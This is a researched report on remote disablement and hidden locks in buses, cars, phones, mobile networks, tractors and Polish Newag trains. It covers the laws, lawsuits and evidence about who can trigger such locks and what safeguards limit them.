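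Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong could connect to each of its buses over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card, to install software updates and diagnose faults. The connection gave access to the control system for the battery and power supply, so Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus could not receive updates over the air, and according to ScandAsia, changing its software required a physical connection.

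Ruter did not report any case of Yutong stopping a bus or trying to. Its tests also eased a separate worry about surveillance, because the buses' cameras were not connected to the internet. Some news coverage made a stronger claim than Ruter did. The Associated Press story in Newsday opened by saying the test showed that the manufacturer could remotely turn the buses off, without Ruter's qualifier "in theory".

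Yutong rejected even the weaker claim. According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company installs updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and they affect comfort, display and diagnostic functions but not vehicle control. This is hard to reconcile with Ruter's finding about the power supply, though Yutong may have been describing what its updates do and Ruter what the connection would allow. Even if Yutong uses its access only as it says, the access remains, and a future owner, a government or an intruder might use it differently. Ruter's experts also found vulnerabilities in an update platform used by Yutong and other companies, and the platform's provider has since fixed them.

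Ruter kept the buses. Their systems are only loosely connected, and all outside communication with the critical ones passes through a single point, so Ruter could isolate them fairly easily. It began building firewalls that give it local control, and a system that delays incoming signals so staff can inspect an update before it reaches the bus. It also planned stricter requirements for future purchases and asked the national authorities for common rules.

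Delaying updates is a sensible compromise, because blocking them altogether would also keep out security fixes. But it may not work for long, since Ruter warned that later buses with more driver assistance will be more integrated and harder to isolate. Nobody had used remote access against the operator of Oslo's buses when this problem came up, but some owners of tractors and trains have already been locked out.

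### The American impaired-driving mandate

In 2021 the US Congress ordered the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to require new cars to have technology that keeps drunk drivers off the road. Opponents call the mandate a government kill switch. The Ron Paul Institute's *US House of Representatives Refuses to Kill the Automobile ‘Kill Switch’ Mandate* (2026), for example, claims that the mandate empowers the government to disable vehicles remotely.

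The text of the law doesn't support that claim. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026) quotes the definition in Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act. The car itself must detect that the driver may be impaired, or has a blood alcohol level at or above the legal limit, and "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation". It must do so passively, which NHTSA understands to mean without any action by the people in the car. The definition mentions no outside signal and no official who could send one. Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD, 2026), which campaigned for the law, points out that it doesn't authorize the government or any third party to shut down a car remotely.

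The law would therefore create a different kind of kill switch, operated by a sensor inside the car. Although the law does not authorize remote access, it does not forbid it, so a manufacturer might connect the sensor to the network it uses for software updates. NHTSA lists cybersecurity and privacy among the issues it must settle before it proposes a rule.

The main obstacle so far is accuracy. Americans make an estimated 227 billion driving trips a year, and NHTSA cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. If each episode is one trip and a detector is right 99.9 per cent of the time, for sober and impaired drivers alike, it would wrongly flag about 227 million sober trips a year and correctly flag about 127 million impaired ones.

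| Driver | Trips a year | Trips the car prevents | Trips the car allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | 226.9 billion | 227 million | 226.6 billion |
| Impaired | 127 million | 126.9 million | 0.1 million |

Nearly two thirds of the drivers the technology stopped would be sober. Sober trips outnumber impaired ones by almost 1,800 to one, so even a tiny error rate among sober drivers produces more stops than all the drunk drivers together. This result is rough because the two estimates come from different sources. NHTSA estimates fewer errors at this accuracy, "millions to tens of millions" a year, but doesn't show its calculation. It also says it knows of no technology that claims to come anywhere close to 99.9 per cent.

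The possible benefit is also large. In 2023, 12,429 people died in crashes in which at least one driver was over the alcohol limit, about 30 per cent of all US traffic deaths. MADD cites an estimate by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that the technology would eventually save more than 10,000 lives a year. If that estimate and the table were both right, the technology would wrongly stop drivers up to about 23,000 times for every life it saved. Whether that is acceptable depends mostly on what happens after a stop. A sober driver who could clear the error with a breath test in a minute would lose very little, but one stranded at night without help might be in danger.

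NHTSA thinks stopping a car before it moves would likely be effective. Stopping a car in its lane once it is on the road could cause a crash, so the agency is still studying other responses, including warning lights.

States already require convicted drunk drivers to use a similar device, an ignition interlock, which keeps the car from starting until the driver passes a breath test. NHTSA says interlocks work. They restrict far fewer people, and do so after a legal process has established a reason. A false alarm rate that would be intolerable for every driver in the country may therefore be acceptable for this group.

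The law told NHTSA to issue a final rule by 15 November 2024. The agency asked for public input in January 2024 and received more than 3,000 comments, but by late October 2026 it had still not formally proposed a rule, according to Fix (2026) in *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE*. The law allows an extension of up to three years, to 15 November 2027. Carmakers normally have no obligation until NHTSA issues its rule, according to Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027*, although some social media posts say the switch will arrive in new cars that year.

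Congress may stop the rule before then. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against an amendment to deny it funding. In June, however, the House Appropriations Committee voted 33 to 26 to block the law's implementation in the 2027 transport budget while preserving money for driver safety research. McGreevy (2026) reported in July, in *Joe Biden mandated all new vehicles come installed with a 'kill switch.'*, that Representative Scott Perry had introduced a bill to repeal the mandate. The committee's block is not yet law. Congress has funded the government at 2026 levels until 11 December, according to the National Association of Counties' *Senate Appropriations Committee releases all twelve appropriations bills* (2026), and has yet to agree on the 2027 budget.

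## Phones: anti-theft locks and American rules on cutting mobile service

Owners can remotely disable stolen phones, much as some lenders disable cars to put pressure on drivers. Since July 2015, two American states have required new smartphones to support this. Authorities can also cut off phone service by shutting down the mobile network. In 2014 California required the government to get a court order before using either method.

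### How Activation Lock works

Apple added Activation Lock to the iPhone in September 2013. According to Apple's *Find My iPhone Activation Lock*, it comes on automatically when the owner turns on Find My iPhone, a service for locating a lost phone. Apple's servers then store a record linking the phone to the owner's account (Intego, *Want to Buy a Secondhand iPhone?*). A thief can erase the phone, but the phone has to contact Apple during set-up and won't work until someone enters the owner's account name and password. The lock works even if the owner sends no signal and hasn't noticed the theft.

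An owner who notices the theft can also turn on Lost Mode, which locks the phone remotely and blocks Apple Pay on it. Apple (2025) advises doing this as quickly as possible, because a thief with an unlocked phone may be able to change the owner's account settings. An owner who gets the phone back can unlock it and keep using it.

The owner therefore decides, and Apple's servers enforce the decision. Apple could presumably refuse to activate a phone even if its owner hadn't requested it, so the owner's control depends on Apple's cooperation. The system also treats whoever knows the password as the owner. Apple warns on an archived support page that people who lose access to their account may be unable to reactivate their own device. It also advises checking for Activation Lock before buying a used phone, since an honest buyer can't use one still linked to the seller's account.

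### The Minnesota and California laws of 2014

Thieves stole 3.1 million smartphones from Americans in 2013, nearly double the number in 2012, according to *No, phone thieves don’t prefer Samsung to Apple* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2014). Prosecutors across the country called for locks that would make stolen phones worthless. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade group, at first opposed the idea but announced a voluntary commitment in April 2014. Digital Trends reports that Apple, Google, Samsung and the largest American phone companies promised to add a kill switch by July 2015.

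Minnesota passed the first state law on smartphone kill switches in May 2014. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 241*, a new smartphone must have an anti-theft function or be able to download one, at no cost to the buyer. The law does not require the function to be on by default or reversible, or give the owner a right to opt out. The requirement was unchanged in 2025, according to the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Sec. 325F.698* (2025). The Christian Science Monitor's *Minnesota passes first-in-nation smart phone 'kill switch' law* overstated the law by describing it as requiring a kill switch in every new phone.

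The rest of the Minnesota law deals with the market for stolen phones. Dealers in used phones must record each seller's identity, film the seller's face and pay by cheque or electronic transfer, which leaves a record that cash doesn't. Police who have probable cause to believe a phone is stolen can block its sale for 30 days.

California's law, SB 962, which the governor signed in August 2014, is much more specific about the lock. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code Section 22761* (2017) applies to smartphones made on or after 1 July 2015 and sold in the state. The lock must be able to stop an unauthorized user from making calls, sending texts or going online, and must survive a factory reset. It does not have to block 911 calls. The phone must prompt the owner to turn on the lock during set-up, which is slightly weaker than having it on by default because the owner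 can decline. Only the owner or someone the owner has chosen may turn it off later. An authorized user who recovers a locked phone must be able to restore it.

A retailer who knowingly sells a phone that breaks these rules may have to pay $500 to $2,500 for each one. Only public prosecutors can sue for this penalty.

A thief can't easily tell whether a phone has the lock turned on, so each owner who accepts the prompt to turn it on makes stealing phones in general a little less attractive.

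### Whether the locks reduced theft

Early phone theft figures from three cities looked impressive. Van Allen (2014) repeated numbers from the New York Times, and TweakTown's *Smartphone kill switch legislation has led to drop in phone theft* gave later ones.

| City | Change in iPhone thefts, reported June 2014 | Change reported in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | −38% | −40% |
| London | −24% | −50%, possibly for all smartphones |
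| New York | −19% | −25% |

The new laws applied only to phones made from July 2015, too late to have directly caused these declines. If a kill switch caused them, it was mainly the one Apple had already introduced, though the threat of regulation may have led other companies to add their own sooner.

The best evidence that the lock itself reduced theft comes from New York. WNYC's *Robbers Are Grabbing Fewer Smartphones* (2015) reports that after Apple introduced the lock, robberies of all mobile phones fell by 16 per cent and iPhone snatchings fell by 25 per cent. If the two figures cover similar offences, thefts of other phones must have fallen by less than 16 per cent or even risen. Better policing alone would probably have reduced thefts of iPhones and other phones by about the same amount. But some thieves may have switched to other brands, in which case the lock shifted some thefts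 to other victims. New York's attorney general published a chart that seemed to show Samsung phones becoming thieves' favourite target, though Elmer-DeWitt disputed that reading.

The choice of cities is another weakness, because officials in San Francisco, London and New York had campaigned for kill switches and had a reason to publicize good results. A Wall Street Journal review, which Commsrisk summarizes, found that theft fell in some cities after Apple introduced the lock but not in others. Consumer Reports (2015) found a national decline in thefts, but it had changed its survey method slightly, which could explain part of the drop.

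Smartphone robberies in San Francisco fell by a further 22 per cent between 2015 and 2016, to 50 per cent below their 2013 level, according to police figures in a 2017 article on MacSurfer. These figures imply that robberies had already fallen by about 36 per cent by 2015, before many people owned a phone that the California law covered. The later drop would be expected as locks spread to more phones, but the article notes that other factors may have contributed.

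London's experience shows that a lock doesn't end phone theft. In 2024, more than ten years after Apple introduced Activation Lock, the city had 81,439 phone thefts and robberies, or about 220 a day, according to Telecompaper's *Mobile UK welcomes mobile phone theft crackdown in London*. A stolen phone that nobody can reactivate can still be sold for parts such as its screen, camera and battery. Thieves may also export phones to places where buyers can get round the lock or want the parts. The London totals don't show how much each trade contributes. Police broke up one gang responsible for 40 per cent of the offences, according to Tahir (2026) in *How London police stole a march on the rampant phone theft*. A gang of that size presumably had regular buyers.

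Offences have since fallen to 71,867 in 2025. There were 39,793 in the first eight months of 2026, 19 per cent fewer than in the same months of 2025. The Metropolitan Police attribute part of the fall to an agreement with Apple to share data, including whether stolen phones reconnect to a network. iPhone thefts fell by 18 per cent in a year, according to The News International's *Apple teams up with London police to crack down on iPhone theft* (2026). *Apple global security change 'protects phones from being stolen'* (Carey, 2026) reported in June that Apple had also made a worldwide security change.

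All of this is hard to separate from the effects of ordinary policing. CBS News' *London police use tech to tackle masked phone snatchers* reports that police credit a dedicated task force, and the Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026) describes more than 700 arrests in a single month. In London, iPhone thefts fell by about as much as phone thefts overall, whereas in New York they had fallen faster. The London figures therefore show no sign of an extra effect from Apple's measures, although the two figures cover different periods and iPhones may make up most of the total.

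### Locks on financed phones

Some phones sold on credit have a lock that the lender controls. Samsung's Knox Guard service, for example, lets a phone company or lender lock a phone after a missed payment, and the borrower's password won't unlock it. As with a lender's lock on a car, the company that triggers the lock is the one owed the money.

An owner, by contrast, has no reason to lock their own phone unless it is missing, and can undo a mistaken lock in a minute. A lender's lock can even make it harder for the borrower to pay, if they use the phone to find work or send the overdue payment.

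SB 962 offers borrowers little protection, because its right to opt out covers only the anti-theft lock that the law requires. The law expressly allows manufacturers, software providers and network operators to offer other locks. A phone can therefore have one lock that its user controls and another that a lender controls.

### San Francisco, August 2011

On 3 July 2011 a police officer for Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), the public rail system around San Francisco, shot and killed Charles Hill at a station. Protesters responded on 11 July by blocking train doors, and one climbed on top of a train. BART said in a letter to customers that the protesters disrupted 96 trains during the evening rush hour, and that crowded platforms are dangerous because people can fall onto tracks with an electrified rail.

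BART police then learned of another protest planned for 11 August. On 10 August they received information that organizers would use mobile phones to direct teams on several station platforms and report officers' positions. BART cut mobile service in parts of its underground system from 4 p.m. the next day. It had planned to cut service for up to four hours but restored it at 7 p.m.

BART could do this without a phone company's help because it controlled the power to the underground antennas. Its spokesperson said that "BART staff or contractors shut down power to the nodes", according to San Francisco Bay View's *To silence protesters, BART pulls plug on cell phone antennas*. BART claimed in its letter that it told the phone companies shortly beforehand, but the spokesperson had said it told them afterwards. Sprint, one of the companies, said it learned of the cut from the news. An AT&T representative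 told Mother Jones that none of the phone companies had taken part (*Getting Around BART’s Cell Service Shutdown*, 2011).

The cut disconnected everyone on the affected platforms, including passengers uninvolved in the protest. BART (2011) noted that passengers could still use station telephones and train intercoms, and it received no reports of passenger emergencies during the cut. Those telephones connected people to BART staff, so they could not replace a call to a relative or a doctor. San Francisco Bay View also found service down at stations other than the four BART had named.

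BART concluded that the cut had prevented protesters from coordinating illegal activity. That is possible, but BART had also sent more than 120 extra police and other staff to the downtown stations and trains, which might have been enough without the cut.

In December 2011 BART's board adopted a policy that limits future cuts to mobile service to "extraordinary circumstances". The policy requires strong evidence of imminent unlawful activity that threatens people's safety, according to BART's *Extraordinary circumstances only for cell phone interruptions*. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the national regulator, had recommended a further condition that the safety benefits outweigh the risks, CBS News reported. These limits are sensible, but BART itself still decides whether the evidence is strong enough.

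The FCC opened a wider inquiry in 2012 with its notice *Commission Seeks Comment on Certain Wireless Service Interruptions*. The FCC warned that any deliberate interruption, "no matter how brief or localized", raises significant concerns, according to TV Technology's *Public notice seeks comment government interruption of wireless service*.

### California's court-order rule

In 2012 both houses of California's legislature unanimously passed a bill requiring court orders for cuts to mobile service. Even BART supported it, but Governor Jerry Brown vetoed it. NBC Bay Area reports that Brown objected to a requirement to apply for an order within six hours of an emergency cut. In a veto message quoted by Government Technology, he argued that requiring officers to make findings could divert their attention from resolving the conflict.

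Brown signed a revised bill, the California Legislature's *SB 380* (2013), the following year. It added Section 7908 to the Public Utilities Code, which barred government bodies from interrupting communications for public safety or to prevent illegal use "except pursuant to an order signed by a judicial officer". The bill kept the six-hour deadline for emergencies but allowed up to 24 hours if meeting it was impossible.

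SB 962 then applied this rule to phone locks. Any government request to interrupt service by using the required lock "is subject to Section 7908 of the Public Utilities Code". Without that clause, officials might have tried to silence protesters by asking manufacturers to lock the protesters' phones, instead of asking phone companies to turn off an antenna.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1034* (2017) repealed Section 7908 and moved a revised version of the rule to the Penal Code, but didn't update the reference in SB 962. A lock ordered by the government would probably still fall under the new rule, which covers intentional disruption of service to even one customer, but a clear reference would leave less room for argument.

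Under the California Legislature's *Penal Code section 11473*, a judge may now approve an interruption only after making four findings.

1. There is probable cause to believe that someone is using or will use the service for an unlawful purpose.
2. Without immediate action, there will be serious, direct and immediate danger to public health, safety or welfare.
3. The interruption is narrow enough to avoid violating free speech and other rights.
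4. People will still have ample alternative means of communication.

The legislature added the last condition in 2017, along with a right for anyone whose service has been cut to ask a court to restore it. That right matters because the judge may approve the order after hearing only from the government. The order must specify the service and area affected and how long the interruption may last, though the interruption can run until the danger has passed instead of ending on a fixed date.

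Officials may act before seeing a judge if there is immediate danger of death or serious injury and no time to get an order. They must then apply for the order within six hours if possible, and within 24 hours at the latest. If they take longer than six hours, they must explain the delay under penalty of perjury. In India, a senior official rather than a judge confirms such emergency orders.

BART cut service for only three hours, so even a prompt application under this emergency procedure might have reached a judge after service was back. But BART probably could not have relied on the exception, because it had its most detailed information the day before the protest and would have had time to ask for an order in advance.

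The rule applies only to governments and to companies acting at their request. It exempts interruptions under a customer contract, so a phone company can still cut off someone who hasn't paid. If an order would cut off a whole area, officials must send it to the governor's emergency office, which may then decide whether to ask the federal government to carry it out.

### Standard Operating Procedure 303

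The federal government has its own procedure for cutting mobile service, Standard Operating Procedure 303 (SOP 303), which grew out of a badly coordinated shutdown in 2005. After the bombings on London's transport system that July, US authorities feared similar attacks and cut mobile service in four New York City road tunnels without warning the phone companies or the public. NSTAC, a committee that advises the president on telecommunications and national security, wrote in *Termination of Cellular Networks During Emergency Situations* that this caused disorder at a time when people most needed to communicate.

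The committee recommended a single process, and federal officials approved SOP 303 on 9 March 2006. It covers shutdowns of private mobile networks in a small area, such as a tunnel or bridge, or in an entire metropolitan area. A state's homeland security adviser or an official at the Department of Homeland Security's operations centre decides to cut service. The request then goes to the National Coordinating Center, a federal office, which asks "a series of questions" to establish whether the shutdown is necessary. The office also confirms that the request is genuine and notifies the phone companies. A similar process restores service when the shutdown is no longer needed.

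Checking that a request is genuine prevents an impostor from shutting down a city's phones with a convincing call. The procedure also settles in advance how service will be restored, which Iranian institutions fought over in public in 2026. The questions let one part of the executive branch check another, but no court takes part at any stage, as Bankston (2012) objected in a post for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group.

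SOP 303 also couldn't have prevented the San Francisco shutdown, because it works through the phone companies and BART cut the power itself. The shutdown still led the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) to ask the department in July 2012 for the full text of the procedure and its questions.

The department replied in August that it could find no such records. EPIC sued in February 2013, and in June the department produced a copy with all but a few headings blacked out, according to EPIC's *Plaintiff’s Opposition to Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2013). The department argued that the procedure was a way to stop terrorists from detonating bombs by phone and that publishing it could endanger people near an unexploded bomb.

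The dispute was mainly about an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act for law enforcement records whose release could endanger "any individual". EPIC argued that the department had to identify the people at risk with some precision, and that anyone who might one day be near a bomb was too broad a group. In November 2013 a federal district judge agreed and ordered the department to release the document, but suspended the order so that the department could appeal.

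The appeals court reversed that decision in February 2015. It held that the exemption doesn't require the government to identify specific people, and that DHS could withhold "much, if not all" of the procedure (Justia's *Electronic Privacy Info. v. DHS* (2015)). It also accepted crime prevention as a law enforcement purpose (the Department of Justice's *Elec. Privacy Info. Center v. DHS* (2015)). The court sent the case back to the district court to decide whether any parts could be made public, and in July 2015 DHS released a version with some new information. The Supreme Court declined to hear EPIC's appeal in January 2016, according to EPIC.

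The public therefore knows who can request a shutdown and which office passes on the request, but not the full text of the procedure. No court ruling now requires the department to publish the questions, which are the closest thing the procedure has to a legal standard. It is also hard to know how often officials have used the procedure. Vice later noted that early reports that the department had shut down Boston's mobile networks after the Marathon bombing in April 2013 were false.

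Some secrecy is reasonable, since a bomber who knew the procedure in detail could plan around it, and an impostor could use the contact details and authentication steps. But publishing the standard for deciding whether a shutdown is necessary doesn't obviously carry those risks. California publishes the findings its judges must make, and India publishes the grounds for its shutdown orders. The issue may soon extend beyond phones, because American lawmakers have proposed giving the department a role in emergency AI shutdowns.

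## Tractors and trains: locks controlled by the manufacturer

Modern farm machines and trains depend on software that the manufacturer writes and often still controls after the sale. In 2022, this control apparently kept armed thieves from using harvesters stolen in Ukraine. In the United States and Poland, owners and repair shops have accused manufacturers of using it to keep repair work away from competitors.

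### The stolen harvesters of Melitopol

Russian forces occupied the Ukrainian city of Melitopol in early March 2022. That spring, troops took 27 farm machines worth nearly $5 million from Agrotek, a local John Deere dealership, according to Fylyppov and Lister's CNN report, *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*. They first took two combine harvesters, a tractor and a seeder, then the rest over several weeks. Some of the machines went to a nearby village. Others travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where GPS last placed them in the village of Zakhan Yurt. When the thieves tried to use the harvesters, which cost $300,000 each, they could not turn them on, because someone had locked them remotely.

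Few uses of remote disablement are easier to justify than locking these stolen harvesters. The machines transmitted their location, so whoever locked them had strong evidence of theft. No Ukrainian police officer or court could have recovered them from occupied territory. The lock could target individual machines, and no rightful user depended on the harvesters while they were near Grozny. If Agrotek ever got them back, it could presumably have them unlocked. A warning period like the one California requires before a dealer disables a borrower's car would only have helped the thieves.

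The lock kept the thieves from using the harvesters, at least for a while, but it didn't prevent the theft or bring the machines back. CNN's contact in Melitopol said the thieves seemed to have found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the protection. The contact added that the thieves could still make some money by selling the harvesters for parts. The $5 million figure overstates the value of the equipment the lock protected, since the contact described the lock only on the harvesters. A seeder is usually towed behind a tractor and may have no engine to lock.

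Everything known about the lock comes from that one contact, whom CNN did not name for safety reasons. The German broadcaster DW and The Kyiv Independent's *CNN* item relied on CNN's report. Farmers Weekly's *Farm machinery stolen by Russian troops remotely disabled* describes a video of tractors and combines on trailers. The video supports the account of the theft but can't show whether the machines would start. The Drive's *John Deere Tractors Stolen by Russia in Ukraine Remotely Disabled* (2022) points out that Deere can control some functions of its machines wirelessly, which makes the story plausible.

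The Drive also noted that none of the reports said who had disabled the machines. The Washington Times (2022) attributed the locking to the dealership, but CNN's article doesn't. If Agrotek locked its own stock, this was much like locking a stolen phone. But if Deere did it, the manufacturer used a power it might also have over farmers' connected machines.

### Why a repaired machine may not start

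A manufacturer can keep a machine out of use without sending any signal. A modern tractor contains many small computers, called controllers, which run the engine, transmission, exhaust treatment and other systems. When a controller detects a fault, its software may reduce engine power or prevent the engine from starting until someone repairs the fault and clears it from the controller's memory.

Software pairing adds another step to repairs. A paired part has its own electronic identity, and the machine accepts a replacement only after a technician registers it using the manufacturer's software. A farmer can therefore fit a good part correctly and still have a tractor that won't run. The manufacturer decides who gets the software, and therefore who can get the tractor running again. If only authorized dealers have it, the farmer must pay for a visit and wait for it, possibly during harvest.

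Pairing has legitimate uses. Some parts need calibration to work properly, and in a case like Melitopol, pairing could reduce what thieves earn from dismantled harvesters because the parts wouldn't work in other machines. But owners don't need to go through a dealer for pairing to prevent theft, as long as whoever registers a part has to prove they own the machine.

### The cases against Deere

In 2022 a federal court in Illinois consolidated 18 lawsuits and class actions over Deere's repair policies, according to AgNavigator's *John Deere to pay $99m in right-to-repair settlement, amid ongoing FTC litigation* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, sued Deere with several states in January 2025. It alleged that Deere gave a fully functioning repair tool only to its authorized dealers, forcing farmers to pay more and wait longer for repairs. *Statement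 of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2026) describes a further allegation that the restriction also brought dealers work that didn't require the tool. This is plausible, since a farmer who has to call a dealer about one fault may ask the dealer to fix other problems during the same visit.

Deere called the FTC's lawsuit baseless. It argued that it could not monopolize repair services because it does not directly provide them (Raza, *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment*, 2026). That defence is weak if Deere profits from the parts its dealers fit. In June 2025 the court refused to dismiss the case (Arnold & Porter, *John Deere's $99 Million Settlement and the Right to Repair Landscape*, 2026).

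Deere has also long cited safety and emissions to defend limits on access to its software. Someone who can rewrite an engine's settings could raise its power beyond what the rest of the machine can safely handle, or turn off the equipment that cleans the exhaust. These risks are real, but they come from modifying the software, which a farmer doesn't need to do to clear a fault or register a new part. American law also prohibits both farmers and dealers from tampering with emissions controls.

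Deere settled both disputes in 2026. In April it agreed to pay farmers $99 million and to provide the digital tools needed to maintain, diagnose and repair large farm equipment for ten years. Deere stressed that the case ended with no finding of wrongdoing, according to Farm Policy News' *Deere Settles Class Action Right-to-Repair Lawsuit* (2026). A few days later the judge asked whether this agreement had made the FTC's case unnecessary, according to Koenig's *'What're We Doing Here?' Judge Asks FTC After Deere Deal* (2026).

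The FTC announced its own settlement on 8 July. By the end of 2026, Deere must give farmers and independent repair shops the same repair resources as its dealers, on terms that take account of what they can afford. It must also tell its dealers not to retaliate against customers who use those resources. Deere will report to the FTC every 60 days while it introduces the tools and once a year after that, including any complaints about access or retaliation. It will also pay $1 million to the five states in the case. The ten-year order still needed the judge's approval when the parties filed it, and the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission v. Deere & Company* page lists the case as pending.

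The order may leave a gap, because Deere has to share a new tool only once more than half of its American dealer locations have it. Ferguson explains that a tool distributed that widely is past the experimental stage. But Deere could give a useful tool to 40 per cent of its locations, perhaps the largest ones, without having to share it. The FTC would have to learn of this from complaints, because Deere doesn't have to report releasing an unshared tool until it reaches the same threshold.

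Repair advocates welcomed the settlement but questioned why the government had not gone to trial, according to *Deere Settlement Is a Win for the Right to Repair* (Lipton, 2026). A trial could have produced a ruling on whether such restrictions are illegal, setting a precedent for other manufacturers' customers. Ferguson, who as a commissioner had voted against suing because settlement talks were under way, argues that settling gets farmers help sooner. Farmers, whose harvests last a few weeks, have still waited four years since the court consolidated the first lawsuits.

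Ferguson describes the order's provisions on access to repair tools but mentions no limit on locking machines remotely. If Deere can lock machines remotely, as someone reportedly did in Melitopol, the settlement seems to leave that power in place.

### Trains that stopped after a competitor serviced them

The Polish manufacturer Newag builds an electric passenger train called the Impuls. The regional operator Koleje Dolnośląskie hired an independent workshop, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), to service its Impuls trains. After the work, the trains would not move, although nothing indicated an error. According to RailTarget, Newag attributed this to a "safety system" that the 20,000 pages of documentation did not mention. So many trains were out of service that the operator had to change its timetable and find replacements.

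The operator at first blamed SPS, concluding that the workshop didn't know how to service modern trains and imposing fines that eventually reached 2 million zloty (€462,000). Notes from Poland's *Polish manufacturer accused of programming failures into its trains* (2023) reports that the operator sent the trains back to Newag, which got them running for an additional fee. But two more trains then failed in the same way while they were waiting to go to SPS, so the workshop could not have damaged them. iFixit's *Polish Train Maker Is Suing the Hackers Who Exposed Its Anti-Repair Tricks* says Newag's explanation began to look suspicious at this point.

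In 2022 SPS brought in members of Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers, to examine the software. They found code that locked trains under conditions that varied from train to train. One condition was that the train had stood still for ten days, or 21 in a later version. Another was that the train was at or near an independent workshop. One train locked itself on 21 November and again on 21 December, and unlocked itself on the first day of the following month. According to Woźniak, in *Newag admits*, the November date matched a service that an independent workshop had scheduled for 2021.

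These conditions did not reliably show who was servicing a train. A train can stand still for ten days because the workshop is full, as happened to the two that never reached SPS. iFixit reports that trains from one batch switched off when they passed through the station at Mińsk Mazowiecki, stranding passengers. The date lock never expired, so it disabled a train for about three weeks every year, long after the service it seems to have targeted.

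Dragon Sector says that nobody can update the Impuls software remotely (Railway Technology). The trains therefore locked without a command from outside, unlike a car or harvester that is disabled remotely. Whoever wrote the code had decided in advance when the trains would lock, and no one looked at the circumstances before a train stopped.

The researchers unlocked most of the affected trains by changing stored settings. They did not change the software itself, because modified software would have needed new certification before the trains could legally run. For the same reason, they did not fix the train with the date lock. Calendify's *We've not been trained for this*, the summary of a later talk by Dragon Sector, reports that operators told Polish parliamentarians they had paid Newag more than €20,000 to unlock one train, a job that took ten minutes.

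### Newag's denial, its lawsuits and the criminal investigation

Newag denies that it caused the failures. Its white paper, *Biała księga chronologia* (2025), argues that the company had no motive, since maintenance makes up only about 5 per cent of its business and its sales depend on a reputation for reliable trains. Newag has also said that its source code contains no locking function and has suggested that competitors or hackers tampered with the trains. It says it has been reporting unauthorized changes to the authorities since 2022, according to Radio Kraków's *Afera wokół firmy Newag nie cichnie*.

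The argument about motive has some merit, because a public scandal could cost a train manufacturer far more than it earns from repairs. But the risk would have seemed small to whoever wrote the locks if they expected nobody to find them. iFixit, which campaigns for repair rights, puts the market for servicing Impuls trains at about $40 million a year.

The suggestion that Dragon Sector added the locks conflicts with Newag's own lawsuit. Woźniak reports that Newag accepts in the suit that the researchers installed no modified software. Another outsider could in theory have added the locks, but would have needed access to several operators' trains. Newag's technicians also managed to unlock the trains, and the company has described their method only as "diagnostics, verification, and validation". This evidence points towards the manufacturer, though it doesn't identify who wrote the code or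 who at the company knew about it.

Newag is suing SPS and individual members of Dragon Sector. According to iFixit, it is seeking about 6.5 million zloty ($1.7 million) in a Warsaw court for copyright infringement and unfair competition, and 5.1 million zloty in Gdańsk for unfair competition and infringement of personal rights. The Warsaw hearings began on 28 August 2024, and the judge refused Newag's request to hold the trial in private. Krechetov and Savenkova reported in *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* that SPS was preparing a counterclaim that summer over the time the trains had spent out of service.

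Newag's copyright claim depends on what counts as an error. The European Union's highest court has ruled that the lawful purchaser of a program may decompile it (translate it back into a form people can study) to correct errors. Newag argues that this exception doesn't apply because the researchers only changed a stored setting and so corrected no error. But researchers can't know which setting to change until they have studied the software. If the courts accepted Newag's argument, a manufacturer could hide a lock in its software and sue the people who found it, because a deliberate lock isn't an error.

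Polish authorities had the findings a year before the country's press published them in December 2023. Poland's digital ministry gave the timeline in a reply to a parliamentary question (Olszewski, 2025). SPS complained to the competition office in about October 2022 and alerted the national cyber-incident team on 5 December. The team judged Dragon Sector's reports credible and presented them to the anti-corruption bureau on 20 December, then to the internal security agency in January 2023. In May, one of the researchers presented them to the government's cybersecurity council in a closed meeting.

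The regional prosecutor's office in Kraków is investigating whether someone deceived the users of several dozen Newag trains and caused them financial loss, according to the national prosecutor's office (Prokuratura Krajowa, 2024). Myrcha (2025), writing for the justice ministry, said one of the investigation's most important aims was to identify who introduced the locks. Prosecutors planned to ask a scientific institution how the trains were built and when the software was installed. The infrastructure ministry confirmed that the investigation was still open in May 2025 (Ministerstwo Infrastruktury, 2025). Separately, the Central Anti-Corruption Bureau began an audit in March 2024 of a regional government's contract for 17 Newag trains (*Inspection of the contract for the supply of electric multiple units*, 2024).

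### Hidden locks and who finds them

| | Harvesters from Melitopol | Deere's repair restrictions | Newag's trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran into the lock | Thieves who could not start the machines | Farmers and independent repair shops | An independent workshop and train operators |
| How the public learned of it | An unnamed contact told CNN | Complaints and lawsuits | Researchers hired by the workshop, then the press |
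| Who could lift it | Not known | Authorized dealers | Newag for a fee, later Dragon Sector in most cases |
| Who bore the harm | The thieves | Farmers, through cost and delay | The workshop, operators and passengers |

Farmers knew they needed a tool they couldn't get, so they could complain and sue, but SPS didn't know a lock existed. It looked incompetent, paid fines for faults it hadn't caused, and had no evidence to show the authorities until it hired specialists. A workshop with less money, or one that had seen only one failure, might have given up the contract. Owners may still be mistaking other locks like these for ordinary breakdowns, so the number of known cases is a poor guide to how common they are.

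Ruter, the Oslo transport operator, had an easier task because it looked for its bus manufacturer's access before anything had gone wrong, and could plan its firewalls while the buses were still running. Buyers could demand such an inspection before they sign a contract, when they can still choose another supplier. They could also require the supplier to list every condition under which the machine will stop.

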